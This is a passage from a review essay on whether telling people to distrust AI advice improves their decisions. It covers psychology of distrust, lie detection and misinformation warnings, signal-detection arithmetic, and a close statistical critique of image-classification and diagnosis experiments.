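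Most participants are students or online workers, who may have less knowledge than professionals to check the advice against. But Vicente and Matute cite one study in which wrong AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants, and another in which biased advice about mental health emergencies swayed both experts and non-experts. The dermatologists, however, hardly used their AI's advice. Results from students could therefore overstate or understate how much professionals rely on AI, depending on the task.

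Even small bonuses can change behaviour. In the film quiz, participants could gain or lose at most 60 cents, yet this doubled the share of right answers, from 7% to 14%, when the AI's answer appeared automatically. Studies that pay nothing for accuracy probably exaggerate how much people would rely on bad advice when it mattered. Nobody can tell from a 10-cent penalty how much reliance would remain if a job or a patient were at risk. Holbrook and colleagues tried to make up for the lack of real stakes by showing participants pictures of civilians and of the devastation after a drone strike. Participants said they took the task seriously, and they were more reluctant to change a judgment of "civilian" than one of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues still caution that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

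Participants can also take a task seriously without believing the cover story. A participant who suspects that the experimenters wrote the advice may look for the trick and catch errors she would miss in a real system, or she may stop caring and click through. Researchers can ask at the end whether participants believed the AI was real and check whether the results hold when those who didn't are excluded. Using recorded output from a real model removes most of the deception but gives researchers less control over the errors.

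Mock-up AIs also nearly always give advice on every case. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that research on AI advice has taken this for granted, although designers can make a system decline some cases. A system that declined whenever it was unsure would make fewer errors, but it would be confident in the ones it still made. People might also take the fact that it answered as a sign that it was right, which would make these errors harder to catch.

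## Why an instruction to distrust could help or harm

Telling people to be suspicious of an AI might help them catch its planted errors, but it could also make them doubt its correct labels. Psychologists have evidence for both possibilities, mostly from experiments without AI. Simple algebra shows how many extra errors people must catch to make up for the correct advice they reject.

### What distrust does to thinking

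Lewicki and colleagues hold that people can trust and distrust the same party at once, so someone could stay vigilant without giving up a useful relationship. Experiments suggest one way this vigilance might work. In 2004, Schul, Mayo and Burnstein showed people a word alongside a signal of trust or distrust, then measured how quickly they recognised a related word. "Dark" made people think of "night" in a context of trust, but of "light" in a context of distrust.

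*The value of distrust* (Schul, Mayo and Burnstein, 2008) tested for the same effect in tasks that depend less on language. In two of its three experiments, participants learned to predict an outcome from a pair of cues, as an employer might predict success in a job from motivation and education. People readily expect both cues to raise the outcome, and they are slower to learn a rule under which education lowers it. The researchers predicted that trusting people would do better when the ordinary rule held, and that distrusting people would do better when the unusual one did. They report that distrust made participants more sensitive to rules they had not expected. Their theory also predicts that distrust worsens performance when things are as they seem.

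Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz (2023), in *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, studied confirmation bias with a puzzle that Wason devised in 1960. People see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Most guess "add two" and test the guess with a series that fits it, such as 8, 10, 12. The experimenter confirms that this series follows the rule, so they keep their guess, although the real rule is any increasing series. Someone who runs a negative test, which means trying a series that breaks her own rule, such as 8, 10, 18, learns that "add two" is wrong.

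In one of the two studies, 40 students first looked at a man's face, supposedly for a memory experiment. Half saw a trustworthy face and half an untrustworthy one. They then wrote down a guess and six test series, and received feedback only after finishing all six. The researchers dropped two students who had called the trustworthy face deceptive. Of the rest, 12 of the 20 who had seen the untrustworthy face tried at least one negative test, compared with three of the 18 who had seen the trustworthy one. Distrust did not make first guesses more original, as all 20 distrustful students began with "add two" or "even numbers".

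Mayo and colleagues claim in their subtitle that distrust improves performance on the puzzle, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that distrust changes how people test their ideas. Six of the 20 distrustful students found the real rule, compared with one of the 18 others (p = .052). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = .09. In the other study, 347 Israeli adults answered a questionnaire about how much they trust people in general. In the least trusting quarter, 69% tried a negative test, compared with 49% in the most trusting quarter, but the two groups did not differ significantly in finding the rule. This isn't surprising, because only 17% of those who tried a negative test found the rule, compared with 1% of the others. At those rates, 20 percentage points more negative testing should raise the share who found the rule by only about three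 points.

Posten and Mussweiler (2013), in *When Distrust Frees Your Mind*, also found that distrust reduced stereotyping, and Mayo (2015), in *Cognition is a matter of trust*, reviewed evidence that it interrupts confirmation bias and routine reasoning. Peters and Visser also cite experiments by Posten and Gino in which distrustful people remembered more, and one in which trusting people accepted more misinformation. They use such findings to argue for "healthy distrust", in which a user keeps using the AI but examines its output critically. Healthy distrust stops her from relying on the AI if and only if relying on it would be wrong.

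The experiments differ from advice-taking in ways that make such a benefit from distrust doubtful. Schul and colleagues distinguish vague unease, which an untrustworthy face in an unrelated task produces, from distrust of a particular target. A message telling people to distrust an AI produces the second kind, which they say can lead people to discount the target's recommendations. They also tie distrust to a suspicion that somebody intends to mislead, and contrast this with the uncertainty of playing a slot machine. A faulty image classifier seems more like the slot machine, so searching for signs of deception won't reveal its errors unless those signs happen to coincide with them.

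The number puzzle is also an extreme case, because almost everyone's first idea is wrong. Mayo and colleagues say that distrust should help on such tasks but may create biases of its own on others. An AI that is right nine times in ten presents nearly the opposite case, because the first idea people get from it is usually correct.

People may not need to doubt anyone's honesty to consider alternatives. Mayo and colleagues cite studies in which people found the rule more often when told to try to disprove their guess. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (2025), Branchini, Bianchi and Burro trained people to identify the opposites of the properties they noticed in the numbers, and this also helped.

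### When people distrust what is true

Mayo, who took part in much of this research, has become more cautious about recommending distrust. Mayo (2019), in *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, emphasised that people can reject information spontaneously and that this may protect them from disinformation. Mayo (2024), in *Trust or distrust?*, answered the title's question with "neither". She still holds that distrust counteracts the tendency to believe whatever one hears. But rejection then becomes the usual response, and distrust can make people more likely to believe disinformation. According to *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, she calls distrust a "double-edged sword" because it can lead people to neglect correct information and adopt conspiracy beliefs.

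The earlier experiments help explain the paradox. If distrust brings alternatives to mind, someone who distrusts an accurate report will think of other explanations, and some of these will be false. In a task with two possible answers, the only alternative to the correct answer is false, so a participant who rejects the correct label "real" has to answer "fake".

Mayo recommends an evaluative mindset, in which people pause to consider whether a claim is accurate before they accept or reject it. In *Trust or Distrust?*, Hebrew University's statement about the review, she says this mindset "prioritizes accuracy over the automatic classification of information as true or false".

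This is closer to healthy distrust than the names suggest, because Peters and Visser also want people to judge each output on its merits. But an evaluative person starts with no leaning either way, while a person with healthy distrust starts out wary. The wording of an instruction therefore matters. Telling people to "be sceptical" encourages them to lean towards rejection, while telling them to "check whether this is right" directs them to the evidence. Distrust instructions usually include both, so if such an instruction changes people's decisions, researchers can't tell which part was responsible.

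### Leaning towards rejection or telling right from wrong

An instruction to distrust AI advice can shift people's response bias, so that they reject more advice of every kind, or raise their sensitivity (d′), so that they get better at telling right advice from wrong. Peters and Visser hope for better sensitivity, while Mayo warns about a shift in bias. Either change would reduce over-reliance, but their effects on accuracy are very different.

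Suppose there are two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p. A person is correct when she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, so

accuracy = p × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

Now suppose an instruction lowers her acceptance of right advice by x and her acceptance of wrong advice by y. She loses px correct answers and gains (1 − p)y, so

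change in accuracy = (1 − p)y − px

Her accuracy rises only if (1 − p)y is greater than px, so y must be more than p/(1 − p) times x. For example, y must exceed 9x if the AI is right 90% of the time, and 4x if it is right 80% of the time. If the AI is right less than half the time, accuracy rises even when x and y are equal.

These thresholds are hard to meet. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and an instruction to distrust it makes people reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong advice but only five points more of the right advice. The instruction prevents 20 errors in the 100 cases where the AI is wrong, but causes 45 in the 900 where it is right.

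How much wrong advice people accept to begin with also limits y. If they accept 60% of it, an instruction can lower that by at most 60 points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, even an instruction that stopped people from accepting any wrong advice would reduce accuracy if it also lowered acceptance of right advice by more than 6.7 points. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, that threshold is 0.6 points, so general scepticism has less room to help when the AI is more accurate.

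In an invented example, a person given no instruction rejects 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, so her sensitivity (d′) is 1.03. An instruction that shifts only her bias leads her to reject 60% of wrong advice and 22% of right advice, which leaves d′ at 1.03. An instruction that improves her sensitivity leads her to reject 60% of wrong advice but still only 10% of right advice, which raises d′ to 1.53.

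| The AI is right in | Accuracy rises only if y exceeds | Change in accuracy, bias shift | Change in accuracy, better sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases | 9x | −8.8 points | +2 points |
| 80% of cases | 4x | −5.6 points | +4 points |
| 60% of cases | 1.5x | +0.8 points | +8 points |
| 45% of cases | 0.8x | +5.6 points | +11 points |

Both instructions reduce over-reliance by 20 points, so that measure does not tell them apart, and neither does comparing the drops in acceptance of wrong and right advice. The bias shift lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points and of right advice by only 12, which looks selective even though the person has become no better at judging the advice. Accuracy can also mislead, because the bias shift improves decisions whenever the AI is right in less than about 63% of cases.

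The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. If following wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the instruction reduces total harm when k(1 − p)y is greater than px. For k = 10 and p = 0.9, y need only exceed 0.9x, so an instruction that just makes people reject more advice, right or wrong, could be worthwhile. This may be the best argument for blunt warnings in dangerous settings, although it leaves out the time people spend checking.

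The test is harder to pass when a question has more than two possible answers. Rejecting right advice still leaves a person with a wrong answer, but rejecting wrong advice now helps only if they then find the right one. If they find it half the time, the gain from rejecting wrong advice is halved and y has to be twice as large.

The value of p must also refer to the same cases as x and y. Researchers who count only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI need the AI's accuracy in those cases, which is usually lower than its overall accuracy. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases but in only 24 of 38 disagreements, the threshold is 4x over all cases and 1.7x over the disagreements.

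### What suspicion does to lie detection

Psychologists who study lying have worked on the same problem for decades. In 1990, McCornack and Levine found that warning people they might hear lies reduced their tendency to believe what they heard but did not eliminate it. One idea at the time was that people might detect lies best at a moderate level of suspicion. In 2011, Kim and Levine compared this with a simpler idea, that suspicion makes people better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 people, who then judged videotaped interviews in which students denied cheating. The results fitted the simpler idea better. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, writes that the gains and losses average out.

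This looks more like a shift in bias than an improvement in sensitivity. Its effect on overall accuracy depends on how common lies are. If half the statements are lies, a gain of ten points on lies and a loss of ten points on truths cancel out. If only one statement in ten is a lie, the same changes reduce accuracy by eight points. Levine and Park formalised this in 2001 with a model that weights accuracy for truths and for lies by how common each is, just as the break-even rule does for right and wrong advice. Levine argues that lies are much rarer in daily life than in the laboratory, so trust usually serves people well, and suspicion helps only where lies are common or especially harmful.

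Levine was responding to two experiments by Stel and colleagues (2020) in which distrust seemed to reverse people's ability to detect lies, rather than leave it unchanged. Trusting participants judged liars as more deceitful than truth-tellers by 1.07 standard deviations. Distrustful participants judged truth-tellers as more deceitful, by 0.89 standard deviations in one experiment and 2.09 in the other. Stel and colleagues attributed the reversal partly to false beliefs about how liars behave, such as the belief that they avoid eye contact.

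Levine has good reason to doubt the result. People usually detect lies slightly better than chance, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Eye contact and similar cues are nearly useless for this, but relying on a useless cue brings people down to chance, not far below it. He suspects that the particular speakers matter more. Some honest people look shifty and some liars look sincere, and most studies use few speakers, so an unlucky selection can produce almost any result. Experiments with a small set of AI errors run the same risk, because a few unusual pictures could make a warning seem to improve or badly harm people's judgment.

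Most lie-detection experiments differ from taking advice from an AI because participants watch a stranger talk and have little to go on besides demeanour. Levine argues that deliberate thinking makes people better at detecting lies when they can check facts, compare a statement with what they already know and ask whether it is plausible. A person judging an AI's label for a picture can look at the picture, so telling her to check could improve her sensitivity. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar film and can't look up the answer is in much the same position as those participants.

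Levine holds that people believe what they hear by default and do not consider deception until something prompts them to. Asking them to rate someone's honesty is enough of a prompt. Studies of AI advice often ask all participants to rate their trust several times, so people who receive no distrust instruction may become suspicious anyway. If so, the comparison understates the instruction's effect on people who had never thought about AI errors.

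### Warnings about misinformation

Research on false news comes closer to a written instruction about AI, because it tests general warnings that do not identify which items are false. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton and colleagues (2020) showed Americans a general warning about misleading articles on social media before they rated headlines. The warning modestly reduced belief in false headlines, but it also reduced belief in true ones. Labels on specific false headlines ("Disputed" or "Rated false") lowered belief in those headlines without lowering belief in unlabeled true ones. Such labels are hard to apply to AI advice, because usually nobody knows in advance which advice is wrong.

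Longer training might do better than a one-off warning. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are two online games that teach players the techniques used to spread misinformation. Earlier papers had reported that players rated false news as less reliable afterwards. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of these studies using signal detection theory. They found that when the true and false items were comparable, the games made players more inclined to call any item false but no better at telling true from false.

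Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar drawback in three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation. All three reduced belief in both false and true claims, even when the message was meant to make people more discerning. These results alone don't rule out a gain in sensitivity, since belief in false claims could have fallen further than belief in true ones.

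People in these studies mostly rated headlines or short claims, often on political topics where they already had opinions. They had little opportunity to investigate and no decision of their own to make. A warning has a better chance of improving someone's judgment when an AI's label appears beside a picture, because she has a decision to make and can examine the picture before accepting the label.

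## The direct test: four experiments with a distrust instruction

Peters and Scharlau tested a warning in this situation in the four experiments of *Interacting with fallible AI*. The 131 participants judged images with the help of labels from a mock-up AI, and about half were first told to be sceptical of the labels. The researchers predicted that this group would decide better, but the two groups did almost equally well, and the small difference in overall performance favoured the group without the instruction.

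### Two tasks and two instructions

In one task, participants had to tell photographs from AI-generated pictures. In the other, they sorted abstract shapes into type A and type B. Under the paper's rules, a blue shape was type A if it was wider than tall, and a red shape if it was taller than wide. Participants knew only that colour, proportions and a curved edge could matter, and had to work out the rules from labelled examples and practice trials with feedback. In a pilot study, some people learned to sort the shapes almost perfectly, while a few never did better than guessing.

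Peters and Scharlau ran each task once in the laboratory and once online. The laboratory participants were 61 students in Paderborn, and 70 German speakers took part online. Everyone judged the 216 images first on their own and later with AI labels. The images came in nine blocks of 24. The labels were right about 90% of the time except in the middle three blocks, where accuracy fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45%. A random draw decided whether each label was right, so the number of errors people saw varied, with an average of 44.

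Before the second session, each participant received one of two descriptions of the AI. The researchers told the information-only group that the AI had done very well in a validation test, that it might still make some errors, and that participants should use its classifications. They gave the distrust group the same information in a different order, and added that the AI's errors can be very obvious to humans and that human intuition is a useful guide even to the less obvious ones. They advised this group to use the classifications but to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on them.

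The contrast between the groups was mild. Both heard that the AI was good, that it could be wrong and that they should use it, and neither heard that it was unreliable. The study therefore compares a recommendation with a more cautious one, and a blunter warning might have had a different effect.

The remark about intuition may also have been bad advice for some of the pictures. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Miller and colleagues in which people systematically mistook AI-generated faces for real ones. People with that tendency who follow their intuition will reject correct "fake" labels.

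### Performance with and without the instruction

The advice raised average d′ across all participants from 0.95 to 1.83. This gain, the study's main measure, was 0.85 in the distrust group and 0.89 in the information-only group.

When the advice was right, d′ rose by 1.4 in the distrust group and 1.5 in the information-only group. When the advice was wrong, d′ fell by 0.64 and 0.68, respectively. Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction reduced over-reliance slightly at most, while increasing under-reliance.

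The paper also lists how many decisions of each kind the two groups made, so the groups can be compared by percentage. All the figures in this table are calculated from those counts.

| | Distrust instruction | Information only |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| Right answers without advice | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Right answers with advice | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Right advice accepted | 85.1% | 85.9% |
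| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Own errors corrected after right advice (relative AI reliance) | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Own right answers kept against wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 65.7% | 65.2% |

With the instruction, acceptance fell by 1.8 points for wrong advice and 0.7 points for right advice. The AI was right 79.7% of the time, so by the break-even rule, the drop for wrong advice had to be at least 3.9 times the drop for right advice to avoid lowering accuracy. It was only 2.5 times as large, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. A person judging 216 images would reject about 0.8 more wrong labels and 1.3 more right ones, a net loss of half a correct answer. The same two drops would have raised accuracy slightly with an AI that was right less than 71% of the time.

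From the same counts, d′, which measures how well people told wrong labels from right ones, is 1.19 with the distrust instruction and 1.17 without it. Bias is 0.45 with the instruction and 0.49 without it, so both groups were reluctant to reject labels, the distrust group very slightly less so. These differences are tiny, but they look more like a greater willingness to reject labels than a better ability to spot wrong ones.

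Neither group was more accurate than the AI. Accepting every label would have given 79.7% right answers, slightly more than the participants achieved. The results for each phase suggest why. Before and after the bad stretch, the AI was right about 90% of the time, while d′ was about 2.0 in both groups. With equal numbers of images in the two categories, that d′ corresponds to at most 84% right answers. In the bad stretch, the AI was right about 60% of the time and participants roughly 70% to 75%. Participants would have gained from trusting the AI more in two thirds of the session, so a sceptical instruction could really help only in the remaining third. In that third, d′ was 1.4 in the distrust group and 1.3 in the information-only group, with widely overlapping intervals.

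Peters and Scharlau also expected everyone to do better after the bad stretch than before it, because seeing so many errors should have taught people to reject them. Performance only returned to its earlier level.

### Answers the AI had confirmed

Acceptance rates suggest that the distrust group relied on the AI slightly less. But its members corrected slightly more of their own errors when the advice was right (by 0.3 points) and kept slightly more of their own right answers when it was wrong (by 0.5 points). *Interacting with fallible AI* does not report these two measures, but they can be calculated from its counts, and on both the instruction made reliance slightly more appropriate.

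The two results are compatible because relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out every case in which the label agreed with the person's first answer. These cases made up about 60% of the total, and people sometimes changed their answers anyway. When the first answer and the label were both right, the distrust group changed to a wrong answer in 9.5% of cases, compared with 8.0% in the information-only group. When both were wrong, the distrust group changed to the right answer in 35% of cases, compared with 32%. The instruction's apparent harm comes entirely from the cases of agreement, mainly because the first answer and the label were both right far more often than they were both wrong.

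The sessions were at least a day apart, so participants usually did not know whether a label confirmed or contradicted their first answer. Many of the changes were probably just inconsistency on hard images, which must also account for some of the changes that count as following the AI.

Reversing first answers that the AI had confirmed made participants less accurate, though. If they had kept all of those answers and otherwise decided as they did, they would have been right about 82% of the time, two percentage points more often than the AI. In the standard two-step task, with only seconds between the two answers, they would probably have reversed far fewer confirmed answers. An instruction to double-check might therefore look better in a study that uses that task, even if it had the same effect on how people treat advice.

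The paper's tables on switching are inconsistent, which matters to anyone repeating this arithmetic. One table splits the decisions by whether the advice was right, another by instruction, and a third by both. The first two have the "switched" and "did not switch" columns the opposite way round from the third. As printed, the first table implies that people switched in 65% of disagreements when the advice was wrong and only 26% when it was right. The third table must be correct, because if its columns were reversed, the distrust group would have accepted 8,051 right labels that matched their first answers, but there were only 7,030 such labels.

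### Did the instruction make performance worse?

The abstract of *Interacting with fallible AI* states that the instruction "does not improve but rather worsens" performance. The discussion section makes a weaker claim, describing no change with a small tendency to worsen. In the dissertation, Peters writes that performance did not differ between the groups. Paderborn University's press release, *AI study shows*, returns to the stronger claim, giving as the key result that encouraging scepticism tends to worsen performance.

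The case for harm rests mainly on the images where the advice was right. On those, the distrust group gained 0.13 less in d′ than the information-only group, and the 95% interval for this difference excludes zero. Whether that means much depends on which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. The study measured each person imprecisely, because 216 answers are a limited sample of what that person would do, and it included only 131 of the people it might have included. An interval that is supposed to apply to people in general has to allow for both.

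The paper's intervals for the change in d′ appear to allow only for the first. This is easiest to show for wrong advice. The standard deviation of d′ across people was 0.83 without advice and 1.56 on the images with wrong advice. Even if the two scores were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the change would be at least 0.73 (1.56 − 0.83). With 70 people, the interval should then extend at least 0.17 either side of the average change. The paper's interval, from −0.79 to −0.57 (one of the minus signs is missing in print), extends only 0.11 either side. The interval for the distrust group is too narrow by a similar amount.

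For the overall gain, margins as small as the paper's would require people's scores in the two sessions to correlate at about .95. That is hardly plausible, since the sessions were on different days and people differed in how much they used the advice. If the correlation was .7, the difference between the groups would be −0.04 ± 0.23 or so, which is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3.5 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of about 2.5. The difference of −0.13 for right advice would have a margin of 0.27, or 0.17 if the correlation was as high as .9, and in either case the interval would no longer exclude zero. The paper's intervals for d′ in each phase, such as 1.8 to 2.3, are much wider than those for the gain and seem to take differences between people into account.

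The study therefore gives little reason to believe that the instruction did harm. It is evidence against a large benefit, but it could easily have missed a gain of one or two points in accuracy.

Peters and Scharlau also report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference between the groups with how well they fit no difference. The data are about 14 times as likely if the instruction made no difference to the acceptance rate as if it did, and about 33 times for the switch rate. Splitting the decisions by whether the advice was right gives factors of between 12 and 33, again in favour of no difference. However, the analysis treats all 28,296 decisions as independent, although only 131 people made them. Decisions by the same person resemble one another, so the data contain much less information than the analysis assumes. The strength of the evidence also depends on the choice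 of test. An ordinary significance test on the same counts, which also assumes independence, gives p = .06 for the acceptance rate, which few researchers would call strong evidence of no difference.

One coincidence deserves a check. Dividing the decision counts by 216 gives 61 people in the distrust group and 70 in the information-only group, which are exactly the numbers of laboratory and online participants. Assigning 131 people at random would produce a split of 61 and 70 about one time in ten, so this may well be chance. But if the decisions had accidentally gone into the tables by setting instead of by instruction, the totals would look just the same, and the tables would compare students with online volunteers. The data are public, so other researchers can rule this out. (The sample description has a small slip of its own. It gives the share of women online as 36.11%, which is impossible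 with 70 people but fits 26 out of 72.)

### Four small experiments

The combined figures hide different results in the four experiments.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| **Shapes** | Distrust group gained more from the advice | Distrust group gained less |
| **Real or fake** | Slight tendency against the distrust group | No difference |

Peters and Scharlau describe the groups in their results section as strongly overlapping in both real-or-fake experiments. They mention a negative tendency in the laboratory experiment only in the discussion, so it must have been small.

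*Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, a 2025 conference abstract by Peters, describes two parallel studies, one with each kind of image. The instruction had the expected benefit for the shapes and tended to do the opposite for the familiar images. This matches the laboratory results, so the abstract probably describes only those experiments. The online version of the shapes task later gave the reverse result, with the same images, training and instructions. That counts against an otherwise plausible explanation of the laboratory results, that the instruction helped with shapes because participants had just learned a rule they could use to check the label, whereas with faces they had only an impression.

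The online participants were older and worked without supervision, but neither difference obviously explains why a benefit would become a disadvantage. Chance is enough to explain the reversal, because each experiment had only about 33 people, or about 16 for each instruction. If scores in the two sessions correlated at .7, as assumed before, the difference between the groups in a single experiment has a margin of error of almost 0.5 in d′ either way. The results of four experiments this small will often differ in direction, even if the true effect is zero in all of them. Peters and Scharlau also see no clear pattern and conclude that the effect of such an instruction may fluctuate or be absent.

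### Trust ratings during the session

Participants rated their trust, their distrust and their use of the advice five times, after the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and ninth blocks. Judging by these ratings, the instruction barely produced any distrust. The distrust group reported 0.17 points less trust and 0.16 points more distrust than the others, and both intervals include zero (−0.12 to 0.46 for the difference in trust). The experiments are therefore a fair test of this instruction, but they can't show that distrust itself is ineffective.

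The sources conflict on whether trust rose or fell as the AI got worse. According to the paper's abstract, trust increased and distrust decreased after the decline. The paper's discussion, the dissertation and the press release report the opposite. In the press release, Paderborn University quotes Peters as saying that people "trusted the AI less and distrusted it more" once its advice got worse. The conference abstract and a differently worded abstract in the university's repository record also report that trust increased, so the mistake is not a late editing slip.

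The printed statistics do not settle whether trust rose or fell. To compare the third rating with the first two, Peters and Scharlau gave the third a weight of 2 and the earlier ones a weight of −1 each, so a positive result should mean that trust had risen. The result was positive (0.17), but they interpret it as a fall. The ratings cannot have been coded backwards, because people with higher trust scores accepted more advice.

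A fall in trust is still much more likely. The researchers also interpreted their other comparisons, including those for self-reported use of the advice, in the opposite direction to the printed weights, which suggests that the table of weights has its signs reversed. In addition, only about half of the labels were right in the two blocks before the third rating, so a rise in trust would be strange. Recomputing the averages from the public data would settle the question.

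The second trust rating, taken just after the block in which accuracy dropped to 75%, did not differ clearly from the first, so if trust fell, it fell later. Peters and Scharlau suggest that trust changes only after longer exposure to errors or more frequent errors. They could not separate the two, because errors became more frequent as exposure went on. A simpler explanation is that a block at 75% accuracy contains only about four more errors than one at 90%, and participants never learned the right answers.

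Peters and Scharlau also report that trust did not recover when the AI did, which they connect with the idea that trust is easy to lose and hard to regain. The evidence for this is thin, because they found no clear change between the third rating and the last two but never compared the last ratings with the first. Trust may have stayed low, or it may have made a partial recovery too small for the study to detect. The baseline ratings are also puzzling. They are 1.77 for trust and 2.12 for distrust on a scale that supposedly runs from 1 to 7, which would mean that people who accepted 77% of the labels had almost no trust in the AI and almost no distrust of it. The ratings may have been rescaled before the analysis, in which case it is unclear how large a change of 0.17 is.

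Distrust rose more in the information-only group than in the distrust group at the third rating, so the abstract's claim of "no difference between the two instructions" is not quite accurate. Perhaps the errors surprised people less when they had heard more about them. However, the interval barely excludes zero (−0.21 to −0.01), and this was one of eight such comparisons for trust and distrust, so the difference could be due to chance.

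The ratings correlated with behaviour. Participants who reported more trust on average accepted more advice (r = .37) and switched to it more often (.43). Those who reported more distrust did both less (−.26 and −.25). These correlations are moderate, and those for trust are clearly stronger than the correlation of about .24 between the dermatologists' trust and how far they moved towards the advice.

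Distrustful participants also lost less from wrong advice (.32) and gained less from right advice (−.26), while trusting participants showed the reverse (−.39 and .38). This would be expected if distrust made people follow the AI less, whether its advice was right or wrong. People who distrusted the AI performed slightly better with it overall (.17) and those who trusted it performed worse (−.21), but the Bayes factors for both are inconclusive.

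Even firm correlations of this kind would not show that distrust improves decisions. People who are good at the task notice more of the AI's errors, which gives them more reason to distrust it, but they would do well anyway. Comparing people with the same first-session score would help separate skill from distrust, but the paper's correlations do not adjust for that score.

### Why the instruction made so little difference

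The simplest explanation is that participants ignored the instruction. Peters and Scharlau tried to prevent this by giving it to laboratory participants once in speech and once in writing, and by having online participants summarise it in their own words. Peters concludes that people must at least have grasped its general tone, but concedes that they may have attached little importance to it. The trust ratings support the second point.

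Peters also suggests that after dozens of labels, participants' own experience with the AI may have mattered more than a paragraph they had read at the start. Both groups saw equally many errors on average. If so, the groups should have differed early on and then become more alike. They did not differ even in the first phase, when d′ was 2.0 in both. But that phase lasted 72 images and contained only about seven wrong labels per person, so an effect that wore off within the first few minutes would have been easy to miss. Peters calls the explanation speculative because the analysis did not examine changes within phases.

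He recommends repeating the instruction during the task, either at random points or just before errors. Random reminders would still be a general warning, and they would show whether people had forgotten the original one. Reminders only before errors would almost certainly help, because people would know which labels to doubt, but they have the same practical drawback as labels on specific false headlines. The nearest practical equivalent would be a system that warns people when its confidence is low.

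The low stakes may also have hidden a benefit of the instruction. Participants could win a bonus but had nothing to lose. Checking every label carefully is tiring, and the instruction gave them no extra reason to make the effort. Peters and Scharlau compare the instruction to the disclaimers that accompany chatbots, but participants in these experiments could check a one-word label against the image in front of them, which is much easier than checking most of what a chatbot writes.

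The researchers did not test whether participants could recognise bad advice, which is the limitation most relevant to scepticism. They suspect that distrust may help only people with enough expertise to doubt the AI at the right moment, and they propose repeating the experiments with specialists. Participants had some of this ability, since the decision counts show that they rejected 55% of the wrong labels and only 14% of the right ones. To do better, they would have had to notice something in the image that they had missed, and the instruction did not tell them what to look for.

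## Warnings and training in classification and diagnosis tasks

Peters and Scharlau warned participants about an AI whose errors had no pattern. Vicente and Matute (2026), at the University of Deusto in Spain, ran three experiments on warnings about an AI that repeats the same error (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*). They reused their invented diagnosis task, in which people had kept making the AI's errors after it was removed. As before, the AI mislabelled only the ten of 60 pictures with one particular, nearly balanced mix of dark and light cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI, including five with that mix.

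### Three experiments with a biased AI

The first experiment had 175 students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. (The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded.)

In the second experiment, 198 online participants read that AI recommendations "can help to reduce human error". Half of them also read that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make erroneous recommendations. The third experiment, with 243 online participants, repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI.

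The table shows error rates on the critical pictures, where an error means following wrong advice, and on the pictures with the reverse mix, where an error means rejecting correct advice. Hardly anyone made mistakes on the remaining pictures. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| | Critical pictures, AI on | Reverse mix, AI on | Critical pictures, AI removed |
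|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** no information | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| **Experiment 2:** no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| General warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| **Experiment 3:** no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| General warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did better on average than the "80% correct" group, but the two did not differ significantly (p = .997 in the second half of the assisted phase). Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that stressing the AI's risk of error works better than stressing its accuracy, because only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group without information. That comparison does not show a difference between the two wordings. Kim and Song, whom Vicente and Matute cite,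 compared the same wordings in another task and found no difference either.

Knowing the AI's error rate also can't be what protected people. The group without information followed more wrong labels than any other group, yet it gave the most accurate answer when asked afterwards how often the AI had been wrong (22% on average, compared with 27% for the "20% wrong" group and 35% for the "80% correct" group).

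While the AI was on, the general warning seemed to work well in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third. The wording was identical, and the difference between the two results could be due to chance. When the two experiments are combined, weighted by their precision, the warning reduced errors on the critical pictures by about 9 percentage points while the AI was on (margin of error 7 points) and by about 12 points after it was removed (margin of error 6 points).

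This combined estimate is better evidence of a lasting benefit than Vicente and Matute's argument from the third experiment alone. They point out that, once the AI was gone, unwarned participants differed significantly from people who had never had it, but warned participants did not. However, the warned group's 15% is still well above the 6% for people who had never had the AI, and the test could easily miss a gap of that size because it corrected for all 36 comparisons between groups and phases. The direct comparison between warned and unwarned participants was not significant.

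The protection may not extend to new cases. The last 25 pictures included five with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the first two experiments, warned participants classified these in the direction of the AI's bias slightly less often than the others did, but the difference was not significant.

### Did the warnings improve discrimination?

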